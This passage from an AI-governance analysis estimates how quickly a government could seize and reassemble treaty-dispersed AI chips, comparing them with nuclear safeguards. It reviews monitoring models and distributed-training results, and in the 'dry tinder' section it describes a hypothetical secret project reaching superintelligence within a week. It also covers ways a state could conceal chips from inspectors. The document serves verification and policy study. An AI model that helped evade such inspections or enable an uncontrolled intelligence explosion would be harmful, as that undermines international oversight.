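A gas centrifuge resembles a chip more closely than plutonium does. It spins uranium hexafluoride gas at high speed to separate the lighter uranium-235 from the rest. One machine raises the concentration only slightly, so engineers pipe many together into a cascade. Producing one significant quantity of highly enriched uranium from natural uranium takes roughly 5,000 separative work units, the industry's measure of enrichment effort. The simplest machines supply about one unit a year, so a state would need about 5,000 of them to produce that quantity in a year.

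A single centrifuge, like a single AI chip, is of little use, and output depends on how many machines run and for how long. The 2015 nuclear deal relied on this by requiring Iran to disconnect about 13,000 centrifuges and store them under IAEA monitoring, which lengthened the time Iran would need to make enough uranium for a bomb.

The same reasoning gives a rough significant quantity for chips. About 130 H100-equivalents can perform 10^24 operations, the draft treaty's limit, in the 90 days between updates to its register, so about 13,000 could perform 10^26 in the same time. The 130 fit in one rack, while 13,000 take about 71 racks, which together weigh 106 tonnes.

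Each of the thousand dispersed sites has nearly eight times the smaller quantity, so all of them need close supervision. But each has only a thirteenth of the larger quantity, while a hub has almost eight times that quantity. Dispersal therefore does much more to prevent a frontier-scale run than to enforce the draft treaty's lower limit.

| | AI chips | Plutonium or highly enriched uranium | Centrifuge cascade |
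|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of concern | 130 or 13,000 H100-equivalents | 8 kg of plutonium, or uranium with 25 kg of uranium-235 | About 5,000 simple machines |
| Weight | About 1 or 106 tonnes | 8 or 28 kg | Tens of tonnes at least |
| Price per kg | $2,000 to $6,000 | About $24,000 for uranium in 1993 | No open market |
| Fragility | Dirt, leaks and frozen coolant cause damage | Low, though plutonium corrodes in moist air | Unbalanced rotors can destroy themselves |
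| Handling hazard | Heavy lifting and electricity | Plutonium is dangerous to inhale, and too much of either in one place can start a chain reaction | Toxic, corrosive gas |
| Signature in transit | None beyond ordinary freight | Radiation, though weak from uranium | Uranium traces on used machines |
| Signature in use | Megawatts of power and heat for large clusters | A nuclear explosion | Low power use, possible uranium traces |
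| Needed at the destination | Power, cooling and a fast network | Metalworking equipment and the other parts of a weapon | Vacuum pumps, pipework, power and uranium gas |

### Finding hidden chips

Nuclear inspectors follow uranium and plutonium partly because they are the hardest part of a bomb to obtain. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, adds that both are rare and emit radiation, which makes them unusually easy to track. Chips emit no radiation, so a detector at a border can't distinguish a crate of AI servers from a crate of ordinary ones, and a switched-off rack in a warehouse emits nothing that would reveal it.

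Once running, however, AI chips draw far more power than centrifuges. Modern centrifuges use around 50 kilowatt-hours per separative work unit. At that rate, the centrifuges in a plant that enriched one significant quantity of uranium a year would draw an average of less than 30 kW, about a fifth of what one AI rack draws. The 71 racks in the larger significant quantity of chips would draw 9.6 MW, more than 300 times as much as the centrifuges. A secret training cluster of that size is therefore much harder to hide than a small enrichment plant, at least from anyone measuring power or heat.

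A government could hide stolen chips for as long as it left them powered off. Inspectors would therefore do best to catch chips as they leave a supervised site. They would have a second chance when a large unexplained electrical load appeared somewhere else, but a few racks could run on an ordinary industrial connection, so it is especially important to catch small lots as they leave.

Chips are also easier to count than plutonium, which often passes through a plant as powder or liquid. The IAEA has to allow for error in measuring plutonium, and a state can exploit that allowance to conceal a theft. Inspectors could count the chips in a 72-chip rack exactly. They would still have to look for dummies, and for chips borrowed from another site for the day of a visit. The IAEA lists both tricks among the ways a state could conceal nuclear material.

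Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips rather than searching for secret data centers, partly because the chip supply chain is narrow. This gives inspectors a place to start counting, which helps make up for the fact that chips, unlike nuclear material, don't emit radiation that inspectors can detect. It is less useful for chips that buyers already have.

### Ageing and disposal

Plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years, so a hidden stock remains dangerous for thousands of years. Chips lose value much faster because NVIDIA releases a new generation every year. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia launches Vera Rubin NVL72 AI supercomputer at CES* (2026) reports that NVIDIA promises Vera Rubin will deliver up to five times the inference performance of Blackwell, the B300's generation, at as little as a tenth of the cost per unit of text.

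Delay could hurt or help a government with stolen chips, depending on the agreement. If the world's stock of chips kept tripling each year, as it did in 2025, a fixed hoard's share of that stock would fall to a ninth of its original level after two years. Plan A would let production continue, so a government that stole chips under that plan would have reason to hurry. Under a complete halt with no new chips, the hoard would keep its share while training methods improved, so the government might gain from waiting.

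Chips are simpler to get rid of than nuclear material. An inspector can watch a machine crush a server in a few minutes, whereas the IAEA ends safeguards on nuclear material only in certain cases, such as when a state has consumed it, diluted it beyond use or made it practically irrecoverable. A country that wanted to reassure its rivals could destroy some of its chips, and no later government could recover them.

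### How each generation changes portability

The H100 server is fairly easy to install elsewhere. It runs on six standard power cords at 200 to 240 volts and takes in room air. A well-equipped ordinary server room can house a few, and a small lift can place one in a rack.

The B300 rack is much more dependent on its building. It puts 1,500 kg on a footprint of 0.64 square metres, or about 2.3 tonnes per square metre, so it needs a strong floor. Lenovo specifies 59 litres of coolant per minute at 25°C, rising to 177 litres at 45°C. A rack that Lenovo ships dry and filled with nitrogen can withstand −40°C, but one with water in it must stay above 5°C, so a government that seized racks in winter would have to drain them before moving them or risk damaging them.

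The next generation, Vera Rubin, needs still more power and cooling. Supermicro's *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* allows for 227 kW of cooling per rack. The metal bar that distributes power inside the rack carries up to 5,000 amps in GIGABYTE's *AI DLC Rack NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72*, compared with 1,400 in Lenovo's B300 rack. Even the eight-chip Rubin server needs liquid cooling and draws about 24 kW, according to 2CRSi's *NVIDIA Rubin vs Blackwell*. A government could spread H100 servers among existing halls, but it would probably need a purpose-built hall for Rubin systems. This suggests that dispersal would delay a seizure longer if the permitted chips were new.

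Operators can work around some of these demands. Supermicro's *SuperCluster GB200 NVL72* (2025) lists equipment that transfers 180 or 240 kW of heat from the liquid to the air, for sites with no cooling tower or water supply. The buyer still has to secure enough electricity. If a government had already prepared a hall with enough power, liquid cooling might add little delay.

Weight per unit of computing power has also fallen. The H100 server weighs about 16 kg per H100-equivalent, while the B300 server and the B300 rack both weigh about 8 kg per H100-equivalent. According to Lenovo's *Mechanical specifications*, one of its servers weighs about 90 kg with H100s and 92 kg with B200s, which are more than twice as fast. Each new generation lets a truck carry more computing power, although the equipment is harder to set up at its destination.

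Rack-scale systems are in one way easier to steal in small lots, because their trays are light for the computing power they provide. In another Lenovo server, the removable unit with eight H100s weighs 73 kg. A B300 tray weighs 29 kg and provides slightly more computing power, about 10 H100-equivalents. The thief would still need a 50-volt supply and liquid cooling to run the tray.

Spare parts are another weak point. Lenovo recommends keeping spare trays on site equal to at least 2% of those in use. For a hub of 100,000 H100-equivalents, that is about 200 trays, with as much computing power as two dispersed sites. Lenovo sells spares in individual packaging, so a storeroom could contain chips already packed for transport. Inspectors who monitored only the running racks would miss them.

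Repairs may also become harder to notice. Huang said in January 2026 that replacing a part meant shutting down the whole rack, and Tom's Hardware describes Rubin's tray-based design as a way to avoid this. Operators would lose less computing time, but inspectors could no longer rely on a rack shutdown as a sign that somebody had removed a tray.

### Where the nuclear analogy misleads

Baker argues that, with enough preparation, the main foreseeable difficulties of verifying an AI treaty would be no worse than those governments managed in nuclear arms control. This conclusion applies to a system that combines verification mechanisms built into the chips with inspections to confirm that those mechanisms are present and intact. It supports counting and checking hardware in general, but it does not settle whether the hardware should be spread across many sites or consolidated in a few.

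The nuclear analogy is weakest when it compares chips to plutonium. Plutonium is itself dangerous and can be taken away from a state, whereas the dangerous product of a cluster is a trained model, which is a file. A model with 120 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 120 gigabytes and fits on a memory stick. If a government finished a prohibited training run and copied the model, recovering every chip would not undo the breach. Other governments must therefore act before the run ends, but they may still have time to recover stolen plutonium before anyone builds a weapon.

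Nuclear agreements also benefit from a physical difference between civilian and military material. Most power reactors run on low-enriched uranium, which can't fuel a bomb without further enrichment. Most AI chips have no equivalent, because the same chip can answer users' questions and train a prohibited model. Scher and Thiergart suggest developing chips that can only run models, which would be the closest equivalent to low-enriched uranium. Until such chips are common, agreements have to separate permitted from prohibited uses by limiting the size of sites and the connections between them, and a government that takes over the sites can remove those limits.

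The quantity that warrants concern is also less stable for chips than for nuclear material. Experts dispute whether the IAEA's 8 kg is the right figure, but the physics behind it does not change from year to year. If training methods became three times as efficient each year, about 4,300 H100-equivalents could do next year what 13,000 can do today, and about 1,400 could do it the year after. Even if no chips were moved, a dispersed site of 1,000 that was safely below the larger significant quantity when a treaty took effect would be close to it within two years.

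## Calculating how long reassembly takes

Nobody has gathered AI chips from a hundred supervised sites to break a treaty, so the only way to estimate how long it would take is to add up the steps. Suppose the example country's government wants 100,000 H100-equivalents in one place. Under the hub layout, it already has them in a working cluster and could start a training run on the day it expels the inspectors. Under the dispersed layout, it must empty 100 sites and set up about 550 racks somewhere else. By the estimate below, this would take about three and a half weeks if a suitable hall is ready, and four months or more if the government still has to build one.

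### The steps and their order

Once the government decides to break out, it sends police or soldiers to the sites. It has good reason to enter all 100 on the same day, because inspectors at the first site would raise the alarm. Technicians shut down the racks, unplug the power and network cables, uncouple the coolant hoses and roll the racks onto trucks. At the destination, other crews connect each rack to power and cooling, wire it into the network and test it. Reassembly ends when one training job runs on all the chips.

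Wiring the chips together takes much more work at the destination than at the small sites. A site of 1,000 H100-equivalents has fewer than 400 B300 chips, which a few switches can connect. Colossus, the 100,000-chip cluster that xAI built in Memphis in 2024, has three tiers of switches, according to NVIDIA. If each chip has one network port, the B300s in a hub need nearly 40,000 links to the first tier, and about as many between each tier and the next to run the network at full speed. Dispersed sites don't need the upper tiers, so the government would have to buy those switches and cables separately, and an unexplained order of that size might reveal its plan to reassemble the chips.

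Several steps can run at once. Crews can empty all the sites at the same time, and builders can work on the hall while the trucks are on the road. Installation can't begin until there are both racks and a hall to put them in. So:

Reassembly time = the later of (day the racks arrive, day the hall is ready) + days to install, wire and test

Most of the reassembly time goes to installing the chips if a hall is ready for them, and to building the hall if not. In the second case, trucking the chips in faster would not let the training run start any sooner.

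### Emptying the sites

The closest precedent for the first few days is Twitter's hasty move out of its Sacramento data center in December 2022, soon after Musk bought the company. Musk called in friends from his other companies. Business Insider reports that they found a semi-truck and some moving vans, used every available truck in the city by the end of the week, and moved more than 700 racks in three days. With almost no planning, the team moved more racks than a hub's B300s would fill.

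AI racks would be harder to move than the ones Twitter moved out of Sacramento. Twitter relocated 5,200 racks and 148,000 servers, which freed 48 megawatts, or about 9 kW per rack, according to Data Center Dynamics' *X/Twitter claims 100m in annual savings after exiting Sacramento data center*. A B300 rack uses 135 kW and is full of coolant. But each dispersed site has only five or six racks, and a separate crew could work at each site.

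Getting the service running again took the longest. According to Fortune (2023), Musk later told the BBC that many functions had depended on that one data center, and that the company lost a lot of functionality and rushed to restore it. A government that moved its racks to a new hall could have similar trouble, although a new training job depends less on the racks' old location than a social network does.

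### Filling a hall

Companies now add a hub's worth of capacity fairly often. According to the changelog of Epoch AI's data center database, Stargate Abilene gained 100,800 B300 chips on November 1, 2026, equivalent to about 255,000 H100s, or two and a half of the example's hubs. A day earlier, Anthropic's Lake Mariner site went from 59,000 H100-equivalents to 293,000. These dates mark when operation started, not when the first rack arrived, so they don't show how long installation took.

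For most sites, Epoch AI has to assume the time between a finished roof and the start of operation. Its analysis of build times allows 150 days for fitting out the interior, installing racks and connecting the network, and longer if the cooling or power is late. Even then the chips may not all be working, since SemiAnalysis' *xAI's Colossus 2 First Gigawatt Datacenter* notes a lag between when a data center becomes operational and when its chips do.

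Colossus 2, the fastest recent build, took six months to reach 200 megawatts, while large clusters built by firms such as Oracle, Crusoe and OpenAI took around 15 months, according to SemiAnalysis figures in Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed*. A hub in the example needs less than half that power, so it might take less time. Gigawatt sites take much longer. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* gives a range of 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to the first gigawatt.

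The first Colossus is still the most useful case, because it was the size of one hub and its builders published separate figures for the building and the racks. NVIDIA says the project took 122 days, and that training began 19 days after the first rack rolled onto the floor. The other 103 days (84%) were spent preparing the site.

Both figures probably understate how long the work took. NVIDIA does not say that all 100,000 chips were running on day 19, so xAI may have started training on some of them while crews installed the rest. xAI's *Our gigafactory of compute* says that a second expansion, to 200,000 chips, took another 92 days. The two phases add up to 214 days, but the same page gives 276 days from groundbreaking to full scale, so the advertised times omit about two months.

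### The worked example

The first estimate assumes a prepared destination, meaning a hall with enough power, liquid cooling, switches and cables already in place for 100,000 H100-equivalents.

| Step | Fast | Middle | Slow | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take control of 100 sites | 1 day | 1 day | 3 days | Assumption |
| Disconnect and load 550 racks | 1 day | 2 days | 7 days | Assumption, roughly in line with Sacramento |
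| Drive to the hall | 1 day | 2 days | 4 days | About 1,000 km a day |
| Install, wire and test | 10 days | 19 days | 45 days | Colossus, with a wide margin either way |
| Total | 13 days | 24 days | 59 days | |

All three cases assume one crew for each site and about 50 trucks. They also assume that no rack is seriously damaged and that installation starts only after the last truck arrives. xAI counted its 19 days from the first rack, so crews who installed racks as they arrived could save a few days.

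The second table uses the middle case for moving the racks and the documented builds for the state of the hall. Its last column adds the 12 days that 100,000 H100-equivalents take to complete a run of 10^26 operations.

| Layout and destination | Racks arrive | Hall ready | Reassembly time | Run of 10^26 finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hub | Already there | Day 0 | None | Day 12 |
| Dispersed, prepared hall | Day 5 | Day 0 | 24 days | Day 36 |
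| Dispersed, new hall at the pace of Colossus | Day 5 | Day 103 | 122 days | Day 134 |
| Dispersed, finished but unequipped building | Day 5 | Day 131 | 150 days | Day 162 |
| Dispersed, new hall at the pace of Colossus 2 | Day 5 | Day 164 | 183 days | Day 195 |
| Dispersed, new hall at the 15-month pace | Day 5 | Day 437 | 456 days | Day 468 |

Reassembly takes 35 times as long in the slowest unprepared case as in the fastest prepared one, and almost all of the difference depends on whether a hall is ready for the racks. Moving every site 1,000 km further away would add one day of driving, which would delay reassembly only if the hall was ready. Without a hall, the racks would sit in storage for at least three months regardless of distance.

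The number of trained crews matters more than distance. If the government had ten crews instead of 100, and each needed two days per site, emptying the sites would take 20 days and reassembly about 42 days. Having more sites helps in this respect, because each one needs people who can shut down and drain a liquid-cooled rack without ruining it.

Whether dispersal helps therefore depends on how quickly the other parties can stop a training run after a seizure. If they can do so within 12 days, the hub layout is safe enough by this measure and dispersal adds little. If they need between 12 and 36 days, dispersal could give them enough time even if the government has a hall ready. If they need two months, dispersal would help only if the government had no hall ready.

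The delay also matters less when the training run is long. *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) puts the original GPT-4's training time at 90 to 100 days. A run of 10^27 operations would take a hub about 116 days, so a 24-day delay would lengthen the whole attempt by about a fifth.

There is a limit to how long a run is worth continuing, because a developer who starts later with better chips, better methods and more money eventually overtakes one who started early. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) puts current growth at 1.37 times a year for chip performance per dollar, 3 times for training efficiency and 3.5 times for spending on frontier training. Converting these to continuous rates and adding them gives the limit:

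1 ÷ (ln 1.37 + ln 3 + ln 3.5) ≈ 0.375 years, or 4.5 months

An agreement that slowed all three would raise the limit, so a violator might accept a run of many months. Spending three or four weeks moving racks would then hardly affect its decision.

### Why a government might be faster or slower

All these times come from companies working openly on their own property, in Colossus's case with NVIDIA's help. A government in breach of a treaty would probably lose access to its suppliers' engineers and spare parts, and some of the operators whose sites it seized might refuse to help or damage the racks. Nobody has published a failure rate for B300 racks loaded hastily by soldiers. The builds cited here are also well known because they were fast, and a less capable organisation would take longer.

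In other ways a government has the advantage. Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* finds that the time needed to get power affects the returns on a data center more than energy prices or tax incentives do, because projects face long waits for permits and grid connections. A government can waive its own permits and take electricity from other users. It may not need the grid at all. Lockwood notes that Colossus drew a significant amount of its power from portable gas generators on-site. A treaty's drafters would therefore be safer planning for the four months that Colossus took, or for less, than relying on the 15-month pace.

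A government could also rehearse on a few sites under the pretext of maintenance, and might then reassemble its chips faster than the fast case in the table. Only an exercise with real racks would narrow the estimate much, and the parties could run one before they agreed on a layout. They still couldn't learn from it whether a government would take the risk, or how quickly its rivals would react.

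### Rules against empty halls

If reassembly time depends mainly on whether a hall is ready, a rule about halls may protect the other parties more than a rule about distance. In the example, not having a prepared hall adds at least 98 days, as much as about 98,000 km of driving. But Article V of the draft treaty applies to chips, so a government could comply fully while keeping an empty hall with 90 megawatts of power and cooling.

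A workable rule might require governments to declare every building with more than about 10 megawatts of unused power and liquid cooling, and to dismantle the surplus or let inspectors lock it. Ten megawatts would run about 11,500 H100-equivalents, which would need about 100 days to perform 10^26 operations. A lower threshold would catch more cheating but also cover many ordinary industrial buildings.

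The agreement itself could create the biggest loophole. Most AI chips are now in large data centers, and dispersing them would leave behind buildings with substations, chillers and cables, which would be ideal places to reassemble the chips. Dispersal therefore makes little sense unless the owners also remove that equipment or use the buildings for something else. Owners would resist this because the equipment is a large part of a data center's cost. In the example, a hub costs $3.3 billion and its racks about $1.65 billion, so everything else makes up roughly half the cost.

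The same arithmetic suggests that a secret hall would cost at most about $1.6 billion, which a large country could afford, but the hall would be hard to hide. Epoch AI finds large data centers mainly by their cooling equipment, and chillers look the same on an empty hall as on a full one. Inspectors could ask about a building with chillers and no declared chips well before any trucks started moving chips.

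Other kinds of building are harder to police. According to *Thoughts on the AI buildout*, the largest data center companies are used to taking over the power equipment of old steel mills and car factories, and Google's first data center of its own stood across from a former aluminium plant. Such sites have electricity but lack liquid cooling and a network, so they would save a violator only some of the 103 days. An ordinary data center would save more time. The 48 megawatts Twitter gave up in Sacramento could power more than half a hub, if the government could cool the racks.

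Prefabricated modules could avoid the rule altogether. Ambition Capital's *The Race for the Warm Shell*, an investor's newsletter, describes units that the American company Crusoe makes in Colorado. Each is about the size of a shipping container and provides about a megawatt, with the power, cooling and chip racks installed. The computing hardware at a dispersed site of 1,000 H100-equivalents draws 0.87 megawatts, so a single unit could hold nearly all of it. If a country built its small sites from such units, the government could tow 100 of them to one field and would need only electricity and a network. Drafters who wanted dispersal to delay reassembly would have to require permanent buildings.

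A limit on spare capacity would suit a halt better than a managed slowdown. Under a halt with no new chips, nobody would have a good reason to keep an empty AI hall. Under Plan A, new chips would keep arriving, and each shipment would need a powered hall. A step like Abilene's in November requires about 200 megawatts of power and cooling, enough for two hubs, to be ready shortly before the chips run. While growth continued at that pace, there would nearly always be a legitimate hall somewhere that was ready for chips, and inspectors would have to guard it as carefully as the chips themselves.

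### How the delay compares with Gan's response window

Gan's model of two rivals that both pause is the most explicit published calculation of how much time an agreement needs. The follower starts six months behind. The time it would take to catch up after secretly resuming, called the response window, shrinks from 12 months to 5.74 months over two years.

Monitoring has to be strong enough to deter cheating and cheap enough that both countries will pay for it. Gan assigns illustrative values of 2.5 to a country when both pause, 1.0 when both race, and 3.2 when it gets away with a secret advance. A cheat whose rival finds out in time falls back to 1.0. If discoveries arrive at random at an average rate of m per month, and the window lasts w months, cheating stops being attractive when

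m ≥ ln((3.2 − 1.0) ÷ (2.5 − 1.0)) ÷ w ≈ 0.383 ÷ w

Cooperation is worth 1.5 more than racing, and each unit of m reduces that advantage by 27, so neither country will accept an m above 1.5 ÷ 27 ≈ 0.056. The two limits are equal when w is 6.89 months, which is the critical window.

| Monitoring cost | Critical window | Cooperation lasts until |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 3.45 months | Month 31.8 |
| Baseline | 6.89 months | Month 18.9 |
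| Double | 13.79 months | Never starts |

Cooperation also ends sooner if the leader reacts slowly. It ends in month 14.8 if the leader needs one month to restart its own programme after a discovery, and in month 10.9 if it needs two. Monitoring makes cheating not worth the risk, but it doesn't make cheating impossible. Even when the deterrence condition holds exactly, a secret advance would succeed about 68% of the time.

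Gan's model has no variable for where the chips are, so any conclusion about layout is an inference from it. The simplest way to add layout is to assume that a secret advance can't begin until the chips work together, and that the other side has the same chance of discovering the breach during reassembly as afterwards. The window then grows by slightly less than the reassembly time, because computing capacity keeps growing in the meantime.

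On this assumption, a 24-day reassembly would extend cooperation from month 18.9 to about month 21.6. A 122-day reassembly would extend it to about month 28, and a breakout begun after that could not succeed before Gan's 36-month pause ended. These estimates are probably too high, because the follower could copy the leader's methods and train smaller models while it waited for the chips. In the model, 81% of the follower's initial progress comes from knowledge that spreads from the leader.

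The benefit disappears if monitoring becomes too expensive. Again by inference, a 24-day delay justifies paying about 9% more for the same chance of discovery, and a 122-day delay about 45% more. The example country's dispersed layout has a hundred times as many sites as its hub layout, so each small site could cost at most about a ninetieth as much to monitor as a hub if the delay is 24 days, or about a seventieth if it is 122 days.

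Delay is most valuable to countries that are closely matched. Gan finds that a follower with the same computing capacity as the leader, but six months behind, would catch up in 4.4 months, which is too short for any agreement at the baseline cost. Adding 24 days of delay would not change that, but adding 122 days would lengthen the window to about 7.6 months at the start, just enough for an agreement to begin.

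The dates depend heavily on what counts as a successful breakout. In Gan's model, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the paused leader, but the leader restarts on schedule and is still first to reach the final milestone, AI that surpasses human experts in every field. The 6.89 months matter only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself. Since the national values are illustrative, the size of the effect is more informative than the dates.

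### The "dry tinder" argument

Some researchers think the window could be much shorter than Gan's. In July 2026, Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* argued that Plan A would create the conditions for an extremely fast breakout. This would happen through a software-driven intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve AI methods on chips that already exist. Plan A holds software back while the stock of chips grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040.

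The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase in computing capacity would make an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. If the agreement collapsed in 2033, the explosion would therefore run 25 times as fast as it would have without the build-up, and a process that would have taken a year might take two weeks. If the agreement collapsed in 2040, the explosion would run about 600 times as fast, and the same process might take less than a day. Forethought concludes that one secret project could reach superintelligence within a week.

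A reader of the LessWrong version, *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, replied that computing capacity isn't the only input. More chips don't speed up an experiment that takes a week to give a result. To fit a year of progress into a day, the AI systems would have to get around nearly every such bottleneck at once, with no time to check whether their solutions worked. This is a good reason to doubt the most extreme figures, but it doesn't rule out an explosion that takes a few weeks or months.

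In *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, one of the plan's co-authors concedes that if the agreement failed, the extra chips could leave the world worse off than no slowdown at all. The co-author still favours adding chips, provided each side can have the other's new chips destroyed if the agreement fails, because governments can guard chips more easily than algorithms and because spare capacity lets developers choose safer but less efficient methods. Zvi's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* also describes the threat of destroying chips as part of the team's answer to this danger. Forethought doubts that governments would detect a breach and decide to act on it within days. It leans towards freezing the number of chips and letting software improve slowly.

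The co-author cites a colleague on the Plan A team who estimates a 50% chance that an international slowdown breaks down or degrades significantly within ten years. The co-author puts the risk of a covert project overtaking Plan A at around 20%. If those figures are roughly right, seizure deserves more attention than diversion, and that favours dispersal. Suppose a breakout needs one week on 100,000 H100-equivalents that are already working together. The other parties would then have 7 days from the seizure under the hub layout, 31 under the dispersed layout with a prepared hall, and 129 or more without one.

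However, a software-driven breakout might not need the chips in one place. Much of the work would be running thousands of AI researchers, which small sites can already do, and running experiments that fit on a few hundred chips. A government that seized a thousand dispersed sites could start both the same day and move the chips only if it needed one large training run at the end.

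## Experiments in training one model across separate sites

Dispersal delays a breakout only if the government has to bring the chips together before it can train a large model. Published experiments show that distant sites can train one model together over a network, losing anywhere from almost none to more than a third of the chips' efficiency. The largest run over the public internet used about a thousandth of the computation of the largest frontier runs, but a government with its own chips and cables would have fewer constraints than the volunteers who carried out that run.

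### Why ordinary training needs fast links

Developers usually give each group of chips its own copy of the model and different text to train on. At every step, the groups average their corrections to the model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output. A full set of corrections, called a gradient, is about as large as the model, and each group usually sends roughly twice that much data to compute the average.

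Developers also divide the model itself among chips, which requires even faster links. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, put the speeds inside a data center at hundreds of gigabytes per second between chips in one server and tens of gigabytes per second between servers. Internet connections typically carry hundreds of megabits per second, about a thousandth of the speed between servers. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that conventional training of DeepSeek v3, a model with 671 billion parameters, would take 5,000 years over home connections that upload 60 megabits per second.

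Conventional training also makes every chip wait for the slowest, so a single failure can stall the whole run. Meta's run for Llama 3 405B, on 16,384 H100s, had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. If the chips were spread across a hundred sites, a broken cable between two cities could also stall the run.

### How low-communication training works

Google DeepMind researchers found a way to exchange data much less often. In the method that Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, describe, each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps and then reports only how far its parameters have moved. If M sites start from shared parameters θ, and site m ends with θₘ, the average change is:

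Δ = (1/M) × Σ (θ − θₘ)

The sites treat Δ as one large gradient and use it to update θ, carrying over some momentum from earlier updates. They all then resume training from the updated θ. With eight workers, the method performed as well as conventional training while the workers exchanged 500 times less data.

*OpenDiLoCo* (2024), a replication, reported slightly less favourable results. With eight copies of a 150-million-parameter model, DiLoCo caught up with the strongest baseline only at the end of training, after 88,000 steps. In the original experiments, it was already approaching and overtaking the baseline at around 64,000 steps.

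The copies drift apart while they train separately, so the loss grows with the number of sites. Epoch AI's estimate, taken from *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025), is that going from one site to eight has the same effect as cutting the training computation by a factor of 1.5. If each further eightfold increase had the same effect, 100 sites would need about 2.5 times as much computation as a single cluster, and 10,000 sites about six times as much. These are rough extrapolations, well beyond the number of sites in the experiments.

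Later methods reduce the traffic further. In *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025), the sites exchange one part of the model at a time and keep training while the data travels. They also send each value in 4 bits instead of the usual 32. According to Epoch AI, the combination needs about a hundredth of the bandwidth of conventional training.

### The main runs so far

The table lists the best-documented runs over ordinary internet or data center connections. A token is a fragment of text, often a short word.

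| Run | Model | Sites | Links | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion parameters, 1 trillion tokens | Up to 14, with 8 H100s each | Internet | 82% of the time spent computing |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion parameters, 1.1 trillion tokens | Up to 20, with at least 8 B200s each | 500 Mb/s down, 110 Mb/s up | 94.5% of the time spent computing |
| Google (2026) | 12 billion parameters | 4 US regions | 2 to 5 Gb/s | Over 20 times faster than conventional synchronisation |
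| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 8.6 billion parameters, 500 billion tokens | 330 machines, mostly with consumer chips | Internet | 63% of the tokens per unit of computing power |
| Orion-100B (2026) | 100 billion parameters | 48 A100s in 5 US data centers | Internet | About 65% of the speed |

The efficiency figures measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the methods. The share of time spent computing also doesn't account for any loss of quality from averaging less often.

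Covenant-72B is the largest of these runs whose total computation is public. In *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026), each site trained for 20 minutes, then paused for about 70 seconds to exchange updates. Each site sent only the largest 1/64 of the values in its update and saved the rest to add to later updates. The compression settings imply uploads of about 2 gigabytes per round, which would take over two minutes at 110 megabits per second, so the 94.5% figure for time spent training may be somewhat too high.

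The finished model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, which was trained on nearly twice as much text in a conventional cluster, scored 65.6% on MMLU but beat the model on several of the other tests. Consilience, a 40-billion-parameter model also trained over the internet, did much worse in the same comparison, scoring 24.2% on MMLU, about what guessing would achieve.

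Google's researchers made a closer comparison by training the same models with a new method and the conventional one. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Decoupled DiLoCo Team, 2026) reports no meaningful difference in test scores at 2, 5 or 9 billion parameters when the chips were divided into eight groups. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) gives average scores of 64.1% for the new method and 64.4% for the conventional one. In simulation, the bandwidth needed across eight data centers fell from 198 gigabits per second to 0.84. These results suggest that the 1.5-fold loss may be too pessimistic an estimate for newer methods, although test scores are noisy enough to hide a small loss.

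In Google's version, no group of chips waits for the others. A coordinating program merges whatever updates have arrived, and late groups rejoin when they can. The team simulated 1.2 million chips that each failed once a year on average. Divided into eight groups, the chips did useful work 88% of the time, compared with 58% for conventional training that could continue on the surviving chips. Companies therefore have a reason to keep improving these methods even for chips in one building, and treaty drafters should expect progress even without military interest.

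Orion-100B has the most parameters, and TAO Daily's *Macrocosmos’ Orion-100B Raises the Ceiling for Decentralized AI Training* calls it the largest run of its kind, but Covenant-72B almost certainly used more total computation. Orion's 48 A100s would need about a year at full rated speed to match it. *Orion-100B*, by the model's developer, Macrocosmos, points out that when every site holds the whole model, the site with the least memory limits the model's size. This matters to volunteers with a few chips each, but a dispersed site with nearly 400 B300s could easily hold a trillion-parameter model.

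Avraham and colleagues avoided the memory limit when training Pluralis-8B by putting only some of the model's layers on each machine. The machines had to exchange intermediate results constantly, and the researchers compressed these about a hundredfold. During the 40-day run, machines joined 669 times and left 607 times.

### How far behind the frontier

Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so Covenant-72B used roughly 4.8 × 10^23 operations. That is nearly half the 10^24 threshold at which the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would ban a run outright. In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest training runs over the internet used about a thousandth of the computation of the largest frontier models, such as xAI's Grok 4. Astral Codex Ten gave the same ratio in July 2026.

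Epoch AI found that the largest internet runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier runs. At those rates, the internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years, but Epoch AI doubts that volunteers and small companies can gather enough chips this decade. It doesn't expect bandwidth to limit such training soon.

This reasoning is less reassuring when applied to a government. The largest active internet network Epoch AI found can perform about 9 × 10^17 operations per second, slightly less than one of the example country's thousand dispersed sites. Volunteers are short of chips, but a government that seized the dispersed sites would already have a million H100-equivalents. The ratio of one to a thousand is therefore weak evidence of what the government could do.

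Training larger models across sites requires more bandwidth. Epoch AI's notes consider a model n times larger, trained on a correspondingly larger cluster. Each exchange takes n times as long, while the computing time between exchanges shrinks by a factor of n^0.7. By that rule, going from INTELLECT-1's 10 billion parameters to a trillion with the same method would require about 2,500 times as much bandwidth (100^1.7). Ordinary internet connections could not provide that, so a seized site's network links matter a great deal.

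### Reinforcement learning

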